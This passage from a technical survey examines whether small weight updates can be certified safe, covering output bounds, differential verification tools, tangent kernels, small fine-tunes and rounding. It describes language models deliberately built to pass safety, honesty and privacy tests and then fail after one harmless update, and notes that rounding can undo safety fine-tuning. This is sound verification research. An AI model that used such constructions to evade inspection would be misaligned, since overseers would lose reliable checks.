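In both networks W₁x is (1, 0), because the matrices have the same first column. The gradient of W₂ is therefore (1, 0), and the gradient of W₁ is zero except for a 1 in the bottom left corner. The step subtracts 0.001 from the same two weights in each network. Afterwards, W₂ and the bottom row of W₁ are both (−0.001, 1).

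On the training input (1, 0), W₁x is now (1, −0.001) in both networks, so the output is −0.001 × 1 + 1 × (−0.001) = −0.002. On the input (0, 1), the plain network has W₁x = (0, 1) and still outputs 1. The skewed network has W₁x = (−1000, 1), so its output is −0.001 × (−1000) + 1 = 2.

| | Plain network | Skewed network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output on (1, 0), before and after | 0, then −0.002 | 0, then −0.002 |
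| Output on (0, 1), before and after | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |
| Largest change in any weight | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The two updates are identical, and afterwards both networks give the same output on the training example, but one network's output has doubled on an input it was not trained on. Replacing −1000 with −1,000,000 would have raised that output to 1,001.

The difference comes from the values inside the network. The plain network keeps the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart. The skewed network turns (0, 1) into (−1000, 1), which has a very large component in the direction of (1, 0). Before the step, W₂ multiplies that component by zero, so it never reaches the output. The step changes the zero to −0.001. (The formal theorem excludes inputs at right angles to each other, as these are, so the example shows the mechanism without being a strict instance of the theorem.)

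Anyone inspecting the weights would notice the entry of −1000, but a large entry is only a warning sign, since the network might never train on an input like (1, 0). Checking for unusual entries is also unreliable because, in a wide layer, someone could spread the same effect over a thousand weights of ordinary size. The spectral norm of the whole matrix is harder to disguise.

Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that passed tests of safety, honesty and privacy but failed badly after a single training step on harmless data.

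Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail. One such model is enough to refute a guarantee, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces them. The researchers do not claim that this is common, and the unmodified versions of their models barely changed after most of the same steps. They do think milder cases, such as a model that goes wrong after several harmless updates, may occur naturally. Their language models were also easier to detect in principle than the networks in the theorem, because the language models' answers differed from an ordinary model's on some possible inputs.

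For inductive verification, the theorem means that a perfect test record at one version cannot by itself support a claim about the next. The inspector also has to use the weights, the update rule or the new version's own answers. The inspector can always test the new version, but doing this at every step is checking each version from scratch, not induction.

### A bound built layer by layer

With access to the weights, an inspector can calculate a limit on how far an update can move the outputs. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, introduce the idea with a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, f(x) = a·b·x. If an update changes a by Δa and b by Δb, the new output is (a + Δa)(b + Δb)x. Dividing the change by the old output gives

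|f̃(x) − f(x)| / |f(x)| ≤ (1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1,

where f̃ is the network after the update. If both numbers change by 1%, the output changes by at most 2.01%. The extra 0.01% appears because the change in b also multiplies the change in a. With 100 such numbers the limit is 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 170%.

The same reasoning works for matrices. Let h be the signal that reaches a layer before the update and h̃ the signal that reaches it afterwards. If the update changes the layer's matrix from W to W + Δ, the result of the multiplication changes by

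(W + Δ)h̃ − Wh = W(h̃ − h) + Δh̃.

The term W(h̃ − h) carries forward the change from earlier layers, and Δh̃ adds the change from this layer's own update. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its spectral norm, so the total is no longer than ‖W‖·‖h̃ − h‖ + ‖Δ‖·‖h̃‖. The ReLU function never increases the distance between two signals, so it can't make the change any larger. Applying this rule to each of L layers in turn gives, for a network without biases,

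‖f̃(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ [ ∏ₖ (‖Wₖ‖ + ‖Δₖ‖) − ∏ₖ ‖Wₖ‖ ] · ‖x‖,

where ∏ₖ means the product over all layers and the matrix norms are spectral.

This bound differs between the two networks that no test could distinguish. In both, W₂ has spectral norm 1 and each layer's update has spectral norm 0.001. The plain network's W₁ also has spectral norm 1, so its output on an input of length 1 can change by at most 1.001 × 1.001 − 1, or about 0.002. The skewed network's W₁ has spectral norm of about 1,000, which gives a bound of about 1.001. Its output on (0, 1) changed by 1, so the bound is almost exact here.

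Bernstein and colleagues proved a relative version, which compares the change in the output with the output itself. Let f have L weight matrices W₁ to W_L, with the same function φ applied to every number after each matrix. Let f̃ have the same architecture but different matrices W̃₁ to W̃_L, and let ΔWₗ = W̃ₗ − Wₗ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Transmission: there are numbers α, β ≥ 0 such that, for all x and y, α‖x‖ ≤ ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ β‖x‖ and α‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖.
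- Conditioning: every Wₗ, W̃ₗ and ΔWₗ has a condition number of at most κ. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

Then, for every nonzero input x,

‖f̃(x) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ (βκ²/α)ᴸ · [ ∏ₖ (1 + ‖ΔWₖ‖_F / ‖Wₖ‖_F) − 1 ],

where ‖·‖_F is the Euclidean norm and k runs from 1 to L. The theorem also bounds the change in the Jacobian ∂f/∂hₗ, the matrix of rates at which the output responds to the values hₗ at layer l:

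‖∂f̃/∂h̃ₗ − ∂f/∂hₗ‖_F / ‖∂f/∂hₗ‖_F ≤ (βκ²/α)ᴸ⁻ˡ · [ ∏ₖ (β/α)(1 + ‖ΔWₖ‖_F / ‖Wₖ‖_F) − 1 ],

with k now running from l + 1 to L. Gradients are built from these rates, so this part helps to estimate how far the next gradient can differ from the current one.

Ordinary training often breaks the assumptions. ReLU turns a vector of negative numbers into zeros, so only α = 0 fits it, and the bound becomes infinite. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, satisfies the assumption. The gradient from a single example has rank one, so in any layer with more than one input and output its smallest singular value is zero and its condition number is infinite. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a little noise in the updates will often make the condition number finite. Even when the condition number κ is small, the bound can be enormous. With 16 layers, β = α, κ = 2 and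 an update of 0.1% per layer, the bracket equals 0.016, but the factor in front of it is 4¹⁶, about 4.3 billion.

The theorem is therefore more useful for suggesting that relative changes multiply across layers than for its numbers. Bernstein and colleagues tested this pattern on a 2-layer and a 16-layer network that classify handwritten digits. They froze each network at ten points during training and moved every layer along its own gradient by a chosen fraction of the layer's size. The loss and the change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially with that fraction in the deep network, and much more mildly in the shallow one.

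### When a decision cannot change

A bound on the outputs can prove that a particular decision will survive an update. Classifiers and language models produce a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer and then turn the logits into probabilities. Suppose the top answer's logit is m higher than the runner-up's, and the bound shows that no logit can change by more than d. In the worst case the top logit falls by d and the other rises by d, which leaves a lead of

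m − 2d.

If no logit changes by more than d, the top answer stays the same whenever d is less than half the gap m between the top two logits. If those logits are 5.2 and 3.0, the gap is 2.2, and a bound of 1.0 guarantees that the top answer keeps a lead of at least 0.2. A bound of 1.2 is too large to guarantee that the top answer stays the same, although it may well do so. The product bound can serve as d because no single logit can change by more than the length of the vector of logit changes.

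The model's confidence in its top answer determines a minimum gap between that answer's logit and any other. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that if the top answer has a probability of at least p, every other answer has a probability of at most 1 − p. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap is at least ln(p/(1 − p)).

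| Probability of the top answer | Gap of at least | Each logit can safely change by up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.30 |

The certificate applies to one input at a time. To cover a set of inputs, an inspector has to use the smallest gap in the set, and near-ties make that gap tiny. When inputs are continuous, such as images with adjustable brightness, the gap can shrink to zero. If the network gives different top answers to two images and someone gradually turns one image into the other, the top two logits must be equal somewhere on the way, and no bound above zero can certify the decision there.

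Text is harder to certify because every token is a separate decision. To certify that a model will write the same 1,000-token reply when it always picks the most probable token, the inspector needs a large enough gap at all 1,000 positions. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the distribution of replies can change even when the ranking of tokens doesn't.

### Why depth weakens the bound

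The product bound grows quickly with depth. Suppose every matrix in a network has spectral norm 2, every layer's update has spectral norm 0.001, and the input has length 1. The output can change by at most 0.004 with 2 layers, about 5 with 10 layers, and about 28 trillion with 50 layers. Half the gap between two logits is rarely more than a few units, so the certificate usually fails already at 10 layers.

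Part of this growth can be real. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks with random weights. They calculated a stretch factor χ, the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small disturbance. Disturbances die out if χ is below 1, but if it is above 1, the network is chaotic and two nearly identical signals move apart as they travel through the layers. With a χ of 1.5, a small disturbance would be about 58 times as long after 20 layers, provided it stayed small enough for the estimate to apply.

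Poole and colleagues then applied this to weights. They considered gradually mixing one early weight matrix with a fresh random matrix while keeping all the other layers fixed. A small amount of mixing slightly changes the early layer's output. The later layers respond the same way to a change in their input whether it came from new data or new weights, so a chaotic network amplifies both. Poole and colleagues call this "weight chaos". In such a network, a weight change that is exponentially small in the depth is enough to make the outputs almost unrelated to their old values.

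Their analysis rules out any general proof that small changes in early layers stay small. It covers only random networks and random changes, so it doesn't establish that a trained network is chaotic.

In other networks, most of the growth is an artefact of the calculation. One example is a random network of the same kind with square matrices, no biases, and the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. If the weights are scaled so that a matrix typically multiplies the length of a vector by 0.9, small disturbances shrink to about 12% of their length over 20 layers. But the spectral norm measures the worst direction instead of a typical one. It is about 1.8 for each matrix, so the product over 20 layers is about 127,000. A disturbance could grow that much only if each layer sent it in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which hardly ever happens in a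 random network. A large bound alone therefore doesn't show whether the network is sensitive or the bound is loose.

### Transformers with limited sensitivity

Developers could try to keep the bound small by design. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices throughout training and changed or removed components whose sensitivity has no upper limit. They used the norms to calculate an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its inputs, with the weights held fixed.

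The table shows results for transformers with 145 million parameters that predict the next token in internet text.

| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (standard training) | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the standard model's accuracy. The model that matched standard accuracy used four times as much training text and had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound is useless in practice because it guarantees an output change of less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far below the smallest positive number a 32-bit format can store.

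The true sensitivity could be much lower than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, suggesting that the network operates far from the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues also calculated the bound with a simple method that combines the limits for individual components, and tighter methods exist. The trade-off was mild at a much smaller scale. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and a lower loss than a public baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

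A bound on sensitivity to inputs matters for weight changes because the output of one layer is the input of the next. If an update changes the weights of layer k, the signal leaving that layer changes by at most ‖ΔWₖ‖ times the length of the signal entering it. The remaining layers see this as a change in their input. Replacing the old layers with the new ones one at a time, and adding up the effects, gives

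‖f̃(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ Σₖ Kₖ · ‖ΔWₖ‖ · ‖h̃ₖ₋₁‖,

where Kₖ is the Lipschitz constant of everything after layer k with respect to its input. In this simplified form the rule covers layers that consist of a matrix followed by a function such as ReLU. For 12 such layers with Kₖ at most 10, signals of length at most 1 and updates of spectral norm 0.001, the output can change by at most 12 × 10 × 0.001, or 0.12. If the only available limit on Kₖ is 10²⁶⁴, the result is meaningless.

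To apply this formula, the inspector needs a separate bound for the part of the network that follows each layer. A bound for the whole network is not enough, because shrinking in one layer can offset stretching in later ones. For example, a network that shrinks its signal by a factor of 1,000 and then stretches it by 1,000 has an overall Lipschitz constant of 1, but if an update changes the output of the shrinking layer, the later layers stretch that change by 1,000.

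The choice of optimizer affects how much of this a developer can know in advance. Muon's update has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate if its approximation doesn't overshoot. Newhouse and colleagues point out that combining such an update with weight decay also limits the weights. With decay strength λ and learning rate η, a matrix of spectral norm s has a norm of at most s(1 − λη) + η after the step, so a matrix that starts below 1/λ stays below it. AdamW offers no comparable guarantee because it doesn't control the spectral norm of its update. Even with Muon, a decay strength of 0.1 allows each matrix a spectral norm of 10, so the product of ten matrices' norms can reach 10 billion.

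Such bounds need not get worse as layers get wider. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2026) measures signals with norms that average over units instead of summing. It proves that, with suitable norms of this kind, the bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights does not grow with width. The bound still contains the norms of the later weight matrices, so depth remains a problem. For the norm that corresponds to Muon, the paper finds that the bound on how fast the gradient can change may grow with the square root of the width in the worst case.

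### Verifying the difference between two networks

Norms reduce a whole matrix to one number. A program can get much tighter limits by following the actual ranges of values through both networks, at the price of far more computation. This is called differential verification. It takes two networks with the same structure, a region of inputs X and a tolerance ε, and tries to prove that

|f̃(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X.

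*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why analysing two networks separately can greatly overestimate the difference between their outputs. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other computes 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The first network's output lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and the second's lies between −2 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference of up to 4.1, but the true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1. The estimate is too large because subtracting the ranges ignores the fact that both networks receive the same x.

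ReluDiff avoids this by tracking the difference between each neuron in one network and its counterpart in the other. At each layer it uses the same identity as the product bound, which adds the previous layer's difference, multiplied by the weights, to the difference in weights, multiplied by the current signal. But ReluDiff computes ranges for individual neurons over the chosen region instead of a worst case for the whole layer. If the final range is too wide, it searches for an input that breaks the tolerance. If it finds none, it splits the region and tries again. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

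Paulsen and colleagues first tested whether the tools could prove a network equivalent to itself. ReluDiff did so in under a second. Of the two established single-network tools they tried, one ran out of time after several hours and the other could not produce a proof.

The main ReluDiff experiments compared 49 networks with copies whose weights had been cut from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413. Cutting the precision changes weights of ordinary size by less than about 0.1%, so the task is a reasonable stand-in for a small training step. However, a real update pushes the weights in a systematic direction, so its effect on the outputs could be larger.

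The largest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. The tolerance was a change of 1 in scores that typically lie between −10 and 10. When three pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed, ReluDiff proved that score changes stayed within this tolerance for all 100 test images. When every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, it proved this for 22 of the 100 within 30 minutes per problem. By the half-gap rule, such a proof guarantees that the predicted digit stays the same only where the top score exceeds the next by at least 2.

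The same group's *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightens ReluDiff's bounds by keeping more information about how each difference depends on the inputs in cases where ReluDiff keeps only a range. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes DiffRNN, an extension of the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, represents the possible values as zonotopes, shapes that encode how several quantities vary together. It tracks one zonotope for each network and another for the difference between them. In tests on digit classifiers and versions pruned by removing some weights or neurons, VeryDiff proved in 352 cases that the two networks' outputs stayed within a tolerance of each other, compared with 175 for the best general-purpose verifier in the comparison.

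Tracking the difference did not help VeryDiff prove that two networks always give the same top answer, and it slowed the tool down. Teuber and colleagues explain that if the old network's top logit may be only slightly higher than the next, even a very tight limit on the difference cannot rule out a change in the answer. They therefore required the same top answer only where the old network's confidence was above a threshold. With that condition, VeryDiff certified 77 cases for networks that classify particle collisions, compared with 18 for the general-purpose verifier. For three networks, however, both tools could prove agreement only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident.

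Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same top answer in a region of inputs is coNP-complete. Earlier work had proved the same for deciding whether their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other. An algorithm that solved every such problem efficiently would mean that P equals NP, so these tools depend on practical cases being easier than the worst ones.

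Incremental verification saves work by reusing an earlier proof. Suppose a verifier had to split a region into 1,000 pieces to prove a property of the old network. After a small update, the same pieces will often work again, so the verifier can try them first and split further only where the proof fails. Unlike differential verification, this proves the property of the new network directly and doesn't need a margin left over from the old network. It suits an inductive argument, but someone first has to find a complete proof for an early checkpoint.

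All of this is far from the scale of a modern language model. ReluDiff's largest test network had about 4 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 44,000 times as many. ReluDiff also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, whereas a transformer has attention layers, which multiply signals by one another. Each of its proofs for the digit classifier covered only small variations of one image, so even 100 successful proofs leave almost all possible images unchecked.

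## Small weight changes with large effects

A training step can change a network's outputs greatly while hardly changing any single weight. This happens when many weights change slightly and their effects on the outputs add up. Worst-case bounds allow for such changes, but they don't show how often they happen or how large they are in practice.

### How small movements add up

Suppose an output sums 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, using weights of typical size 0.01. The contributions partly cancel, so the output has a typical size of √10,000 × 0.01, or 1. Every weight then changes by 0.0001, which is 1% of its typical size. If each weight increases where its input is +1 and decreases where its input is −1, every change raises the output, and the total increase is 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output changes by only about √10,000 × 0.0001,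 or 0.01, which is a hundredth as much.

This ratio grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs and weights of typical size 1/√n, each weight has to move by only 1/n to change the output by 1. That is 1% of the weight's size for 10,000 inputs and 0.1% for a million. Gradient descent coordinates these movements because the derivative of the sum with respect to each weight is that weight's input, which gives the gradient the right sign for every weight.

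### The neural tangent kernel

For a short enough update Δ, the new output is approximately

f(w + Δ, x) ≈ f(w, x) + ∇f(w, x) · Δ,

where ∇f(w, x) lists the rates at which the output on x changes with each weight. Suppose the update is one step of gradient descent on a single example x′ with target y′, and the loss is half the squared error. The output on any other input x then changes by about

−η · (f(w, x′) − y′) · K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

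The function K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on x′ changes the output on x. In the example with 10,000 inputs, K(x, x′) is the number of entries in which x and x′ agree minus the number in which they differ. If the learning rate is 0.0001 and the output on x′ is 1 below its target, one training step on x′ moves every weight by 0.0001 and raises that output by 1. The same step raises the output by 0.5 on an input that agrees with x′ in three quarters of its entries, and changes it by about 0.01 on an unrelated input.

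Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the layers of a fully connected network grow infinitely wide, this kernel approaches a fixed function at the start of training and stays there for any fixed length of training. The result assumes random starting weights and smooth activation functions. Each hidden unit's signal changes less as the width grows, but the units' combined change remains large enough for the early layers to contribute to learning.

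In networks of finite width, the neural tangent kernel is only approximately constant during training. When Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps, the kernel stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000 but grew noticeably at a width of 500. Doubling the kernel has the same effect on the outputs as doubling the learning rate, so the narrower network became more sensitive to updates during training, although the learning rate never changed.

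*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a similar formula for language models, showing how one step on one example changes the log-probabilities of answers to another prompt. The formula also explains a side effect of training a model away from an answer. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and a step of size 1 on the logits pushes down the last one. The probabilities become about 95%, 4%, 0.4% and 0.02%. The second answer's probability has more than halved, even though the step targeted only the last answer. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, because most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already the most likely. So an inspector who knows that an update only discouraged one rare answer can't assume that the others stayed the same.

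### Lazy training

In very wide networks, the individual weights may hardly move during the whole of training, even though the network goes from random outputs to fitting its training data. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" when the first-order estimate made at the starting weights w₀ stays accurate until training stops. They argue that the cause is the scale of the model's output, and that width matters mainly because it often changes this scale. For a squared-error loss, training is lazy when

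κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖∇²f(w₀)‖ / ‖∇f(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. The three norms measure the distance to the target, the curvature of the output as the weights change, and its slope.

A model that multiplies two weights, a·b, and has a target of 1 shows the difference:

- From a = 1 and b = 0, κ is 1. Gradient descent with very small steps ends near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, so both weights move a long way and the slope changes with them.
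- From a = 100 and b = 0, κ is 0.0001. The model reaches the target when b has moved by 0.01, and a moves by less than a millionth.

In the second case the weights have moved by only 0.01% of their length, but the output has gone from 0 to its target. Chizat and colleagues proved more generally that if the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor α, with the loss rescaled to match, the weights move a distance of order 1/α over a fixed training time. A network can therefore learn everything it was trained on while its weights barely move.

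Lazy training is probably not how most useful networks learn. Chizat and colleagues found in experiments that common image-classifying networks performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

Multiplying the slope by the step gives an estimate that ignores curvature, so its error grows roughly with the square of the step. The toy network sin(1000w) has a slope of 1,000 at w = 0. For a step of 0.0001, the estimated change is 0.1 and the true change is 0.0998. For a step of 0.003, the estimated change is 3, but the true change is 0.14.

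The slopes also change as the network learns. An inspector can use the formula to predict how the next update will affect the network's response to a given prompt, but would need to recalculate the slopes along the way to predict the effect of a thousand updates.

### A coding model changed by 0.003%

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much a very small update can improve a large language model. They fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model, on successful coding sessions by a stronger model. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a product of two thin matrices to add to it. In the released model, the adapted matrices had a combined Euclidean length of about 1,354, and the update had a length of 0.042, or 0.0031% of that. More than 97% of the weights in those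 matrices did not change.

The researchers tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. In their set-up, the unmodified model scored 63.3% and the fine-tuned model scored 69.1%, an increase from about 56 to 61.5 tasks per run. NVIDIA reports 60.7% for the unmodified model, but the researchers' figure is the fairer baseline. Scores on tests of general ability, such as science questions and reading long documents, changed by less than 2 points.

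The gain probably looks slightly larger than it is, because Sandha and colleagues chose this checkpoint for its results on a subset of the same benchmark:

| Training step | Relative weight change | Tasks solved out of 67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0.0022% | 46 |
| 100 (released) | 0.0031% | 52.5 |
| 125 | 0.0038% | 51 |
| 158 | 0.0044% | 49 |

The figure for step 100 is an average of four runs, while the others come from single runs, so the decline after step 100 could be chance. The researchers give no score for the unmodified model on these 67 tasks, so the table can't show how much of the improvement had happened by step 75.

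The effect on each token was tiny, but it compounded over long tasks. Later in training, the model assigned the actions in the coding sessions a log-probability about 0.0005 higher per token, measured on examples it had not yet trained on. This makes a typical 79-token action about 4% more likely and a sequence of 40 such actions nearly five times as likely.

A control experiment separated the length of the change from its direction. Nemotron's weights are stored in BF16, and the learned update changed a typical weight by only 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding erased most of the update. What remained had a third of the original length and pointed in a rather different direction. To train the released model, Sandha and colleagues rounded the weights at every step and calculated the loss on the rounded version, so training could find a change that worked after rounding.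 They trained the control with the same data and settings but rounded only at the end. Its weights moved as far as the released model's, by 0.0031%, but it scored 63.5%, almost the same as the unmodified model, so the distance the weights moved did not distinguish the improved model from the control. The control also lacked some adjustments that matched training to the software that later ran the model, so rounding may not explain the whole difference in scores.

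### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Their method changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

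Here U, Σ and V describe the two directions in which W stretches its input most. The matrices P₁, P₂, … are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂, …, which many weight matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The 76% baseline is doubtful because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%. On the harder MATH500, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, while training all the weights raised it to 78.2%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers.

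Each of the 13 trained numbers shifts whole matrices, so the update can alter a very large number of weights in a coordinated way. Its small size doesn't show how far the weights moved. The model also probably didn't learn mathematics from 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. The results cover only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance. Still, judging an update by its size in bytes can be misleading, because a few numbers can be enough to bring out an ability that the model rarely used before.

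### Updates that leave most weights unchanged

Ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust every weight, but it also seems to leave most of them almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, the figure was 86% after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

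The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the updates had almost full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. For two training methods, the researchers repeated the training from the same starting model but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models did at least as well on average as the originally trained models. Every weight was also within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the original training may have moved most weights by less than that.

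Part of the pattern comes from how computers store weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that BF16 can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 0.000001, a typical Adam step is smaller than the learning rate, so crossing the threshold would take at least 80 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, where these small changes add up. The BF16 weight can therefore stay unchanged for a long time and then jump to the next value.

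*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that the pattern arises because reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest directions, and that rounding only exaggerates it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. This share is a poor measure of functional change, because these models improved at reasoning or at following human preferences while most of their stored weights stayed the same.

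### Single weights with large influence

A 2024 paper, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that setting one particular weight to zero could leave a language model unable to write sensible text. A fault or an attack that changes such a weight could therefore severely damage the model.

Later research tested whether these weights are also good ones to train. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes experiments that trained only 100 to 8,192 of them, and others that also trained the eight entries around each one. As the title indicates, selective training failed. LoRA, by contrast, can change the signals that reach these weights without changing the weights.

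The two findings are compatible because deleting a weight changes it much more than one training step does. Deleting a weight of size 1 changes it by 1, while a training step might change it by 0.000001. An inspector has good reason to check that the most influential weights are intact, but ordinary training can alter a model's behaviour without changing those weights.

### Why rounding often does little harm

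Developers often round a finished model's weights to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory. This changes nearly every weight it is applied to. In the common 8-bit format FP8, neighbouring values are about 6% to 12% apart, so rounding typically changes a weight by around 3%, about a thousand times the relative change in the fine-tuned Nemotron. The 4-bit format NVFP4 is coarser. If the largest weight in a block of 16 is 0.06, the others can only have sizes of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.06, so a weight of 0.024 becomes 0.02, a change of 17%.

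NVIDIA publishes a version of Nemotron-3.5 that mixes these two formats. Sandha and colleagues list scores for the unmodified 16-bit and low-precision versions on 11 benchmarks, most of them measured by NVIDIA. On ten of these, the scores differ by no more than about 2 points. The exception is DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, where the score fell from 24.7% to 18.2%, a loss of about seven of its 113 tasks. NVIDIA also trained the low-precision version to imitate the original, so these results don't show that rounding alone would have had such a small effect on most scores.

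Such large changes can matter less than much smaller ones because the effect of a change depends on its direction. In the sum of 10,000 inputs, rounding each weight of 0.01 by 3% moves it by 0.0003. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the inputs, they mostly cancel, and the output changes by about 100 × 0.0003, or 0.03. Weight changes a third as large move the output by 1 if they are coordinated so that their effects add up. Training a rounded model to imitate the original reduces the effect of rounding further, because it tends to produce errors that cancel on the training text.

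Errors that cancel on most inputs can still add up on a few. If an input's signs all matched those of the rounding errors, the output would change by 10,000 × 0.0003, or 3. Such a match would be extremely rare among random inputs, but real inputs aren't random.

Large enough random changes can also have substantial effects. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If a typical weight is about 0.02, this is a relative change of 5%. Small models mostly got worse, but the share of random changes that improved accuracy on a given task grew with model size. These changes often reduced accuracy on other tasks.

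Gan and Isola then tried 3,000 random changes to a model with 3 billion parameters, kept the 50 that did best on training problems, and combined the resulting models' answers by voting. On GSM8K, this fixed the format of answers to 19.0% of the questions and solved another 12.3% that the original model had got wrong, while 0.7% went from right to wrong. Much of the gain was therefore superficial. Picking the best of thousands of random changes is also a crude search for a good direction, so the result doesn't mean a single random change would usually help this much.

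The table compares these cases. The last two sizes are rough estimates.

| Change to the weights | Relative size | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron, trained on rounded weights | 0.003% | Terminal-Bench score rose from 63.3% to 69.1% |
| Nemotron, rounded only after training | 0.003% | Score went from 63.3% to 63.5% |
| Nemotron, stored in 8 and 4 bits | 3% or more | Score went from 60.7% to 62.8% in NVIDIA's tests |
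| Larger Qwen2.5 models, random noise | 5% | Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others |

Rounding can also undo a small, deliberate update. When Sandha and colleagues added the update they trained for the 16-bit Nemotron to the low-precision version, rounding removed 93% of the update's length, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. They also cite earlier research in which 4-bit rounding reversed training meant to make a model forget something. If developers add a safety property through a small update and then release the model in 4 bits, a check of the 16-bit version may not apply to the released model, even if the two have almost the same benchmark scores.

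## Sharpness and training at the edge of stability

The effect of a small weight change depends on its direction, and training changes which directions are sensitive. Curvature measures this sensitivity for the training loss. Gradient descent tends to increase the curvature until a standard guarantee of progress no longer holds, but training usually still works.

### The guarantee and its assumption

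Suppose the loss depends on one weight x and has the shape of a parabola, L(x) = ½cx². The number c is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as x moves. The slope at x is cx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηcxₜ = (1 − ηc)xₜ.

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a positive curvature must be below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200.

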